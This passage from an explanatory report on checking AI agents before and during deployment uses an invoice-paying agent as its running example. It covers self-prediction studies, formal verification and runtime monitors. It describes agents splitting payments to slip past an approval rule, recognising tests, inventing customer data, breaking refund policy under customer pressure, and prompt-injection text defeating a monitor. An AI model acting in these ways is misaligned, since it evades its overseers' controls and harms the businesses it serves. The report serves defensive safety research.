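A company could ask the agent what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning. They measured how often each model misbehaved or succeeded under different conditions in nine evaluations, then asked the model to predict those rates. For example, a model might abandon a correct answer under pressure more often on law questions than on physics questions.

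When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did, so the predictions were almost useless. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. It was 0.28 when they saw the same questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general". The models seem able to partly predict how AI assistants behave, but not much about how their own behaviour differs. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

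The average behaviour of other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. Its correlation was lower on two tests of whether agents break company policy, at −0.09 and 0.38. Models differ most on those tests, so self-knowledge would have been most useful there, but the correlations for the models' own predictions were only 0.11 and 0.22. The models had seen only the start of each task, which may be too little to predict a long interaction. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting.

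Other experiments have found that models have some self-knowledge. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and the models did this better than other models given the same information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help to predict it more than explanations by other models do, even when those models are stronger. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, no better than they predicted other models'.

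These results may be compatible, because it is easier for a model to predict something about its answer to a given question than to predict how often it will break a rule under various conditions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast in earlier work, where several models predicted their own outputs fairly well but did barely better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. The company needs the second kind of prediction, so it learns almost nothing from the invoice agent's promise never to pay without approval.

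### Predicting success from what a task demands

A separate predictor can forecast an agent's behaviour better than the agent itself can, at least on questions of ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task's demands on 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 or more. Most cover abilities and knowledge, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe. Two others measure how unusual a task is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one.

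A language model follows written instructions to rate the demands of each task. The researchers applied these ratings to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and ran 15 models on them to find the level of demand each model could handle. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For more precise forecasts, they trained a small predictor, called an assessor, on each model's successes and failures. They report that it predicts individual results better than systems trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

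The invoice company could use an assessor to refer an invoice with three currencies and a disputed tax rate to a person before the agent tried to handle it. But the assessor forecasts only whether an agent can do a task. To forecast whether the agent will follow the approval rule, the company would also need a measure of propensity, such as the one Romero-Alvarado and colleagues proposed.

### Reading a choice before the model makes it

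Probes, the simple classifiers that can detect a model's sense of being tested, can also detect its preferences. A linear probe takes the numbers *x* inside the model, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results:

$$\hat\mu = w^\top x + b.$$

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utility of an outcome from a model's internal activity as it processed that outcome alone. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices between outcomes almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices.

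*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applies the method to choices between tasks in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe uses the model's activity at the marker that ends a message to predict how much the model will favour the task. It scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones when the model had no special instructions, but higher when the researchers had the model play an evil character.

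That reversal suggests that the probe tracks what the model favours at the moment instead of just recognising harmful subjects. It also suggests that a single reading of a model's values before release can't be relied on afterwards. A forged email that got the invoice agent to adopt a different role could change its preferences, and a reading taken during testing would not show this.

These probes also predicted choices between predefined options. The invoice agent chooses among actions that nobody has listed, and it may not decide to skip an approval until forty steps into the task. A developer could run a probe throughout the task and pause the agent when the reading changed sharply. But the developer would first have to check that the readings predict unapproved payments in the agent's own harness, including when a supplier is trying to mislead the agent.

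## What can be proved about an agent before it is released?

A proof requires a precise statement of the rule, though it doesn't require knowing the agent's goals. The invoice rule is harder to state precisely than it looks, because the obvious version is wrong.

### Stating the invoice rule

Temporal logic has symbols for events and for the order in which they happen. Let *pay* be true at any step where the agent makes a payment above £10,000, and let *approve* be true at any step where a manager records an approval. *G* means "at every step", *O* means "at this step or an earlier one", and the arrow means "if … then". A first version of the rule is

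$$\varphi_1 = G(\textit{pay} \rightarrow O\,\textit{approve}).$$

φ₁ requires that a manager has recorded some approval before the agent makes a large payment. Suppose a manager approves invoice 7 on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent pays invoice 8, which is for £25,000. The trajectory satisfies φ₁ because an earlier approval exists, even though nobody approved invoice 8. After a single approval, φ₁ permits every later payment.

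The company can correct this by tying each payment to its own invoice:

$$\varphi_2 = \text{for every invoice } i:\; G(\textit{pay}_i \rightarrow O\,\textit{approve}_i).$$

This rules out Tuesday's payment, but the agent can still split an invoice, as in the earlier example. If it pays an unapproved £12,000 invoice in two payments of £6,000, $\textit{pay}_i$ is never true and the trajectory satisfies φ₂. To close this gap, the company can let $\textit{total}_i$ be the sum paid against invoice *i* so far, including the current payment:

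$$\varphi_3 = \text{for every invoice } i:\; G(\textit{total}_i > £10{,}000 \rightarrow O\,\textit{approve}_i).$$

The formulas still leave gaps. A supplier could send two invoices for £6,000 instead of one for £12,000, or change the amount after a manager has approved it. An agent that never pays anybody also satisfies all three formulas, so the company needs another requirement, such as paying each approved invoice within 30 days.

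Suppose someone proves that the agent always satisfies φ₂, and the agent then makes the two payments of £6,000. The fault is in the specification, which doesn't express what the company wanted, and not in the proof. The proof would be false if some trajectory broke φ₂. Computers are good at catching false proofs, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof. But no program can tell from φ₂ alone that the specification is wrong, because φ₂ contains no logical mistake.

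### Searching every state

Model checking needs a diagram of the states the system can be in and the steps between them. Here is one for a £12,000 invoice, which the agent may pay in full or in two equal payments. The payment tool refuses any single payment above £10,000 unless a manager has approved the invoice.

| State | Approved? | Paid so far | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | £0 | agent pays £6,000 → B; manager approves → D |
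| B | no | £6,000 | agent pays £6,000 → C; manager approves → E |
| C | no | £12,000 | manager approves late → F |
| D | yes | £0 | agent pays £6,000 → E; agent pays £12,000 → F |
| E | yes | £6,000 | agent pays £6,000 → F |
| F | yes | £12,000 | none |

The model checker starts at A and lists every state that is one step away (B and D), then every new state that is two steps away (C, E and F). It then finds no new states, so the search is complete. The only payment above £10,000 leads from D to F, and D has an approval, so φ₂ holds. φ₃ fails because in C the agent has paid £12,000 without approval. The checker reports the path from A through B to C, in which the agent makes two payments of £6,000. If the company makes the tool reject any payment that would take an unapproved total above £10,000, the step from B to C disappears and φ₃ holds.

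The diagram replaces the language model with a free choice among the steps the table lists for each state. The result therefore covers every model the company might use, including one that recognises tests or treats a forged email as genuine. Dantas and colleagues describe a 2026 system called AgentVerify that treats the model in much the same way, though they rate the study as having a high risk of bias. The drawback is that the proof can't assume the model will choose sensibly. It also fails if the table omits something the agent can do, such as writing to the approval database, which would let it move itself from A to D.

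Another option is to check a plan the model writes in advance instead of the model itself. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, GPT-5 turned plans into state diagrams for a model checker. It scored 96.3% on a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms, but nobody had verified that the diagrams meant the same as the plans. An invoice agent decides what to do as replies arrive, so it may have no complete plan to check.

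Checking can still find mistakes in how a company has arranged its agents. AgentProof, another system in the survey, examines the fixed workflow that connects agents, tools and people. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a policy on human sign-off. A sample of 18 can't show how common such failures are. The check took under a second for workflows with up to 5,000 nodes, and a company could run this kind of check before spending anything on tests.

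Larger models quickly become unmanageable. Ten invoices with six states each have about 60 million combined states, and 20 have nearly four quadrillion. Engineers can often avoid this by checking one invoice alone and proving separately that invoices don't affect one another. That proof would have to rule out mistakes like the one in φ₁, where an approval for one invoice counted for another. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while some programming tasks need hundreds.

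### Violations within a fixed number of steps

Bounded model checking searches for violations within *k* steps. Let $I(s_0)$ mean that $s_0$ is a permitted starting state, $T(s_i, s_{i+1})$ that the system can move from one state to the next, and $B(s_i)$ that a state breaks the rule. A program called a solver then looks for states that satisfy

$$I(s_0) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i,s_{i+1}) \wedge \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} B(s_i).$$

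The solver searches for a run that starts in a valid state, takes only possible steps, and reaches at least one bad state. It chooses both the agent's and the manager's actions, so the search covers even the worst agent that the tools allow.

With *k* = 1, the search finds no violation of φ₃ in the original table, and with *k* = 2 it finds the split payment. If each payment could be at most £1,000, the first violation would come with the eleventh payment, and a search of ten steps would find nothing. A search that finds no violation proves φ₃ only if *k* steps are enough to reach every reachable state. Two steps are enough in the table, but the number needed for a large system can be hard to establish.

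If a harness stops each run after 50 steps, setting *k* to 50 would cover a single run but not a series of runs, because the payment records survive from one run to the next. An agent could pay £6,000 today and £6,000 tomorrow. To account for this, the company would have to include every state that an earlier run could leave behind among the permitted starting states.

### Adding probabilities

Probabilistic model checking replaces the free choice with a probability for each step, and calculates the chance of reaching a bad state. If $x_s$ is that chance from state *s*, and $P(s,s')$ is the chance of moving from *s* to *s'*, then for every state that isn't bad

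$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'},$$

with $x_s = 1$ for a bad state and 0 for any state from which no bad state can be reached. Suppose the agent starts paying in halves without approval on 1% of these invoices, and after doing so makes the second payment without approval 20% of the time. Then $x_A$ = 0.01 × 0.2, or one in 500.

The calculation is exact, but the probabilities have to come from tests or records. If the 20% comes from two failures in ten observed cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 56%. The answer could be anywhere from about one in 4,000 to one in 180, even if the 1% is exactly right.

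The table also assumes that the agent always behaves the same way in state B, whereas a language model's choice depends on everything it has read. The company could split B into two states, according to whether the supplier has sent a demanding email, but it would then have fewer observations of each. It could also assign probabilities to the agent's choices but not the supplier's, and calculate a worst-case forecast: the highest chance of failure under anything the supplier might do. Such probabilistic methods are rare so far. ProbGuard, which uses its model to warn of violations during a run, is the only probabilistic system among the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues review.

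### Errors in translation

Few invoice clerks can write temporal logic, so companies will want a language model to translate their rules into it. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the weakest point in the process. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark that tests how well models translate plain descriptions of tasks into PDDL, a formal language that specifies a task's objects, starting state and goal. GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but correct in meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model with special training reached 34.2%.

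These results come from old models on one benchmark, and PDDL problems describe tasks rather than safety rules, so today's error rate for a rule like the company's could be much lower. But the pattern is similar for temporal logic. Leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time, yet Dantas and colleagues found no study of open-ended tasks in which fewer than 10% of the formulas had the wrong meaning. Some systems ask the user about ambiguous words or split a long requirement into parts, which reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them.

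φ₁ shows why such errors are dangerous. It is a valid formula, it reads like the company's rule, and a model checker could correctly report that an agent satisfies it. The company would then trust the agent more because of a proof about the wrong rule.

One precaution is to write a dozen short trajectories, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and check that the formula classifies them the same way. A payment made on another invoice's approval would reveal the flaw in φ₁, and a split payment would reveal the flaw in φ₂. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. Comparing φ₂ and φ₃ would produce the two payments of £6,000, and a manager could decide whether to allow them. This won't help if both candidates have the same gap, which is likely when one model has written both.

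### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of proof to far more capable systems, an aim they call guaranteed safe AI. They combine three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

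For the single invoice, the table is the world model, φ₃ is the specification and the model checker is the verifier. The framework's own examples include self-driving cars, data centres, machines that synthesise DNA and interventions in the climate. The guarantee can be either that harm is impossible or that its probability is no higher than a stated limit.

The case for proof begins with the weaknesses of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone can hide a trigger in a model so well that finding it by testing is computationally infeasible. An agent may also recognise a test and behave well only during it. A proof that covers every output avoids all three problems, and the verifier doesn't have to understand how the AI works. The world model may be much simpler than the AI, just as the rules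 of chess are simpler than a program that plays the game well.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. The model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a 50-step invoice task and a model that is wrong once in 1,000 steps, this bound is about 95%. So the company learns more from a proof than from its 3,000 tests only if the world model is extremely reliable.

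### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson (2024) gives the fullest criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He points out that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Engineers used formal verification to prove that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions.

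Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. He thinks the proof would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion. Measuring the body to start the simulation would also be hard. A project at Google took years to map one-millionth of a brain. Even with a proof, a buyer couldn't easily confirm that it applied to their machine. The same is true of a model that a company rents over the internet.

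Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature, and its users don't need complete measurements of the starting conditions. She adds that guarantees can be probabilistic, since a proof can establish that a failure has at most a 1% chance. If the world departs from the model, monitoring can detect this and hand control to a simpler, safer system.

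A sound model can still be too vague to be useful, like one that puts an agent's failure rate between 0% and 100%. A commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that sound models of the real world can be informative enough to matter. Ammann's example of a workable approximation is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, using three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beats most human players, which shows that rough models can be useful. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the example doesn't show that rough models can support guarantees.

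Dickson may also demand more than some of the proposals require. A reader of his post objects that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that can't make certain known pathogens, and that checking a sequence against a list doesn't require simulating a body. Dickson's objection is weak against that proposal, but it is strong against another in the same paper, which describes an AI that would use a model of how molecules cause disease to keep the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence below a set limit.

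People are hard to model for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow for a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. This works for φ₃, because the table lets the manager approve at any time or never. But if the agent lies to the manager to get an approval, the trajectory still satisfies φ₃. A specification that forbade misleading the manager would require a model of what managers believe. In another comment on Ammann's post, a reader asks how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

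### Practical work in 2026

Dalrymple also started a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK research funder, to put these ideas into practice. Its goals were to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to persuade governments that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that building better proof tools for them would achieve more than developing specialised AI to use the tools. The agency cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new plan in May 2026. She writes in her *Safeguarded AI* thesis that £18 million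 meant for training models has gone to the tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is focusing first on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027.

Dickson had argued that AI would help with proofs sooner than with modelling the world. The new plan partly fits that forecast because it starts with software, where his objection about physics matters least. But ARIA attributes the change to fast progress in AI and slow progress in diplomacy, not to a failure of modelling. It also still plans to cover physical systems such as power grids.

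Much of the new work concerns what agents produce, such as code that comes with a proof of its correctness. If the invoice agent writes a program to calculate tax, a proof can establish that the program is correct whatever the agent's motives, but not that the agent will pay the right supplier. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-built tools that come with proofs but doesn't consider them a substitute for other AI safety work.

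### A limit in principle

No general method can answer some questions about programs, however good the tools become. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem covers "sometimes orders an unapproved payment" but not "is less than 1,000 lines long", which concerns the program's text.

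Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply this to harm. Their proof has three steps:

1. Take any program *T* and input *I*, with *T* isolated so that it can't harm anyone by itself.
2. Build a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something that harms people.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when *T* stops, so a procedure that could recognise every harmful program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

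They conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, by which they mean a machine far more intelligent than any human.

The proof shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is impossible to check. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. A checker may answer "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell", and a company that rejects every "can't tell" agent will reject some safe agents but accept no unsafe ones. The search of the six-state table always finishes because the number of states is finite.

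Designers can also prevent some harms without analysing the agent's program. Suppose the invoice agent runs *T* and then tries to make an unapproved payment. If the payment tool refuses every such payment, the company doesn't need to know whether *T* stops. The impossibility proof assumes that the program can perform a harmful operation, and here the designer has removed it. This works for payments because they all pass through one tool, but it wouldn't work for harm that an agent could cause through ordinary emails, since nobody can list the harmful ones in advance.

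### The price of agents that can be checked

Alfonseca and colleagues considered this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would be useful only without such restrictions. To help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, it would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. This argument concerns usefulness, not computability, and it is much weaker for an agent that pays invoices.

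The restriction would still create work for the invoice company's staff. Its agent couldn't write to the approval database, run its own code or pay a supplier who wasn't on the list. Suppose the company receives 2,000 invoices a month and 15% fall outside these limits. If a person spends ten minutes on each, that is 50 hours of work a month. For more open-ended jobs, such as research or negotiation, a much larger share of the work might fall outside any limits that a proof could cover. One of Ammann's commenters asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI did only tasks that people could formally verify. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that using AI only to build verified tools, instead of having generally capable systems, would be uncompetitive.

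However, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that much of the work has to be done only once. After someone has written a good specification and world model, checking the next AI system against them should take little work. For example, if the invoice company replaces its language model, it has to run its 3,000 tests again, but a proof that assumed the model could do anything its tools permit still holds as long as the tools and permissions stay the same.

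## Do rules enforced while the agent runs make prediction unnecessary?

The proof about the six-state table held for any language model because the payment tool blocked certain payments whatever the model output. Runtime enforcement applies the same idea to working agents. A checker written before release examines each action the agent proposes and blocks any that break a rule. If every payment must pass a checker that works, the company doesn't need to predict whether its agent will try to pay without approval.

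### Blocking an action before it is too late

An agent that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions, so researchers had an early reason to build programs that check an agent's actions as it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one such program, called a shield, which engineers compute before the agent starts learning. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. Either way, it interferes only when an action could endanger safety.

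A shield has to look ahead. In one of their examples, a car is heading for a cliff. A checker that objected only to driving over the edge would act too late, because the car has to brake while it still has room to stop. To find the last safe moment, engineers treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes a move *e* and the agent answers with an action *a*. Let $W_0$ be all the states in which nothing bad has happened. The computation then removes states in rounds:

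$$W_{k+1} = \{\,s \in W_k : \text{for every } e \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \text{next}(s,e,a) \in W_k\,\}.$$

The procedure stops when a round removes no states. From any remaining state, the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that lead to another remaining state.

Suppose the bank lets the invoice agent schedule a £12,000 payment for five o'clock and doesn't allow cancellations. Scheduling it breaks no rule, since no money has moved and a manager may approve the invoice before five. But if the manager doesn't, the money will leave without approval and the agent can't stop it. So the first round removes the state "scheduled but not approved", and the shield blocks the agent from scheduling the payment until a manager has approved the invoice.

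This calculation requires a model of the environment, which can be rough but has to allow for everything the real environment might do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates such models automatically for small grid worlds. In one, which has a slippery floor and lava nearby, the software calculates the lowest achievable chance of ever touching the lava, and the user chooses how strict the shield should be. The company could shield its payments this way, because an invoice has only a few states, but not the agent's emails, because nobody can generate a similar model of everything a supplier might write.

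### One payment through a rule

Rule systems for language-model agents usually compare a proposed action with the current situation and don't compute what could follow. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers the rule, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. The invoice rule could have the same form:

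```
rule @large_payment
trigger Payment
check
    total_above_10000
    !invoice_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Suppose the agent tries to pay an invoice for £14,200. AgentSpec intercepts the call before the payment tool runs. It adds the £14,200 to whatever the company has already paid against that invoice and checks whether the invoice has been approved. If the total is above £10,000 and there is no approval, the agent pauses until a person confirms the payment. Otherwise, the payment goes through.

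AgentSpec can also respond by stopping the agent, carrying out a fixed action such as writing to a manager, or having a language model reconsider the step. If the company chose the last option, it would again have to predict what a model would do.

Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions by agents controlling robots, and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios they tested. The checks took milliseconds. These results depend on well-written rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them, the robot rules identified 71% of the hazards, and the driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

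### Checking order as the model writes the action

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed a system called Agent-C for rules about order, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. It works while the model is still writing its next action:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then the arguments, such as an order number.
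2. Agent-C provisionally adds this call to the record of earlier calls and their results. It can also look up facts in the tools' databases, such as who owns the order.
3. A solver, like the one used in bounded model checking, looks for any continuation of the record that would satisfy the rules.
4. If there is one, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the call and the model tries again, with a penalty that makes the same call less likely.
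5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context and the agent carries on.

The solver's test is weaker than a shield's because it requires only one acceptable continuation, even one that depends on someone else's cooperation. If the rule covered only money leaving the account, Agent-C would let the invoice agent schedule its five o'clock payment, since the manager might still approve it. To block that, the company would need a separate rule about scheduling.

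Deleting part of a model's output requires access to the model's probabilities for each word, which a company renting a model usually lacks. For rented models, Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again. This enforces the same rules but can be less effective. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this method reduced the share of shop tasks completed within the rules from 42.1% to 36.5%.

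Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the shop and airline tasks from τ-bench and report that agents followed the rules 100% of the time. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 93% of ordinary shop tasks, but in 24% of those where a simulated customer tried to get it to break policy. One customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for goods bought with a credit card. Claude tried to issue the refund although its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

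The 100% covers 165 ordinary tasks and 34 hostile ones, under rules that the researchers had already translated into Agent-C's language. This result mostly follows from the design, because a call that breaks an encoded rule never runs. It isn't strong evidence that the encoded rules capture everything the shop wants. Some of the rules also depend on the agent reporting truthfully. The researchers added a tool that the agent calls to record that a customer has agreed to a transaction. An agent could call it without asking the customer and still satisfy a rule that required only the call. The invoice company should instead take approvals from a database that its agent can't write to.

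### The verifier tax

An agent that has its actions blocked may be safe and still not do its job. Researchers therefore measure the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and without breaking a safety property. If $S_i$ is 1 when task *i* succeeds and $V_i$ is 1 when the agent breaks a rule, then over *n* tasks

$$\text{safe success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i\,(1 - V_i).$$

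*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of checking agents' actions as they run, using two small models over 2,970 runs of τ-bench. It reports that a checker intercepted 94% of one model's rule-breaking calls on shop tasks, but that in most settings the agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks. The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) when their actions were planned and checked. The paper calls this extra token use the verifier tax.

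The checker did little harm to the agents' work. Without it, the same agents had safe success rates between 0% and 2.6%, and adding it changed their overall success, safe or unsafe, by less than four percentage points. Agents failed after most blocks, but they failed almost as often without them. Runs with a rejection but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Tool errors alone lowered success to 13.1%, and runs with both tool errors and a rejection succeeded 7.7% of the time. The remaining question is why the checker did so little to help.

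The main reason was that agents made up customers' identities. In one run without a checker, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. The checker was a second copy of the agent's own model, working from written instructions, and such checkers struggle to distinguish identifiers found in the records from ones the model made up. According to one table, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs contained invented data, which is hard to reconcile with a 94% interception rate unless that rate leaves out inventions the checker didn't recognise. Sah and colleagues propose replacing this part of the checker with a fixed rule that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results.

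Dantas and colleagues give the verifier tax their lowest rating for certainty, because it rests on one study that nobody has replicated. Agent-C's results on the same family of tasks are much better:

| Study | Model and tasks | Checker | Safe success without checker | Safe success with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, shop | language model | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Sah and colleagues | GLM-4-9B, airline | language model | 0.7% | 4.7% |
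| Kamath and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, shop | fixed rules | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | fixed rules | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues | GPT-5, airline | fixed rules | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Stronger models explain only part of the difference, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than either model in the first study. The two studies also counted violations differently, so the absolute figures aren't comparable. The changes within each study are more informative, and they suggest that an agent can follow enforced rules and complete more tasks. However, when Qwen3-32B ran under Agent-C, ordinary tasks took 44% longer than they did with no restrictions.

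### Contracts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) adds a statement of what the agent can expect from its surroundings. A contract pairs an assumption, such as "the policy service supplies valid authorisations", with a guarantee, such as "the agent refunds only authorised amounts". If something goes wrong, the company can see whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. A program turns each contract into a checker that monitors the agent's tool calls. One example contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes $50, the checker rejects the refund before any money moves. It can also send the agent a message identifying the contract that applied and what to do instead.

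They tested contracts on customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Without any stated rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted tasks but avoided only 32% of the forbidden ones. With contracts, it completed 90% and avoided 98%. With the rules in the prompt instead, it completed 64% and avoided 94%. When a second language model judged each call, it completed only 24% and avoided 98%. The judge reduced success much more clearly than the checker in *The Verifier Tax* did, whereas the contracts' fixed rules barely reduced it.

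These results are good partly because the procedures were already explicit enough to turn into contracts. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, the company whose software they built on.

Contracts are less effective at enforcing duties, because a checker can block a forbidden action but can't make the agent perform a required one. If a contract requires that every refund eventually be confirmed, the agent hasn't broken it until the session ends, because it could still send the message. Xiao and colleagues' system reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session and records a failure if it doesn't act. Paying approved invoices within 30 days is a duty of this kind, so the company still has to predict how reliably its agent will pay them.

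### What the tool-call record leaves out

Runtime checks are only as reliable as the record they read. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from several benchmarks through existing monitoring programs. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something or making a payment. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, these rules flagged 70% of successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29% of runs with no attack. For a company with 2,000 harmless invoices a month, that false-alarm rate would mean about 580 unnecessary stops.

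The problem was missing data, not the logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains a recorded approval, because the user speaks only once, at the start. Every payment therefore looks unapproved under these rules, and the monitor flags payments in general. The benchmarks also lack timestamps, so a monitor can't apply a rule such as "consent expires after 24 hours". The invoice company can avoid both problems by recording each approval with its invoice number, amount and time.

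With more detail in the record, the payment rule could flag only payees who hadn't appeared earlier in the account data. This cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. Attackers can write to some of the material that the monitor reads, and planted text that made a payee look familiar defeated this rule in 94% of the runs it had flagged. The rule was then changed so that it treated a payee as familiar only if the payee's details came in answer to a lookup the agent had made. This stopped all the tested attacks without reducing detection.

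Some harm involves no forbidden tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models, and their contracts cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that the contracts missed, the agent made no malicious call. Such an attack might only distract the agent from its task or affect what it told the user.

Both groups also used R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The five general rules flagged only 24% of the unsafe records, because most of the harm lay in the meaning of text, as with bad advice or a breach of privacy. Contracts flagged 87%, but Xiao and colleagues had written them from R-Judge's own list of risks. A company would do as well only if it could list its own risks as completely before release.

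### Named, observed and blocked in time

Enforcement can replace prediction for a harm that the company can name in advance, observe in its records and block before it takes effect. An unapproved payment above £10,000 meets all three requirements, provided the company sets up its checker properly. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives four conditions under which blocking really does prevent a harm. For payments they are:

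- Every payment goes through the checker.
- The system finishes one check and payment before it starts the next. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could each propose £6,000 against the same unapproved invoice, and both could pass because neither payment is on record yet.
- The checker rejects every payment that would break the rule. This depends on having written the rule correctly.
- A payment doesn't go out if the checker rejects it or fails to answer. Some systems let actions through when a checker times out.

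If all four hold, a violation can never occur, because the record starts with no violation and each proposed payment is either blocked or leaves the record free of violations.

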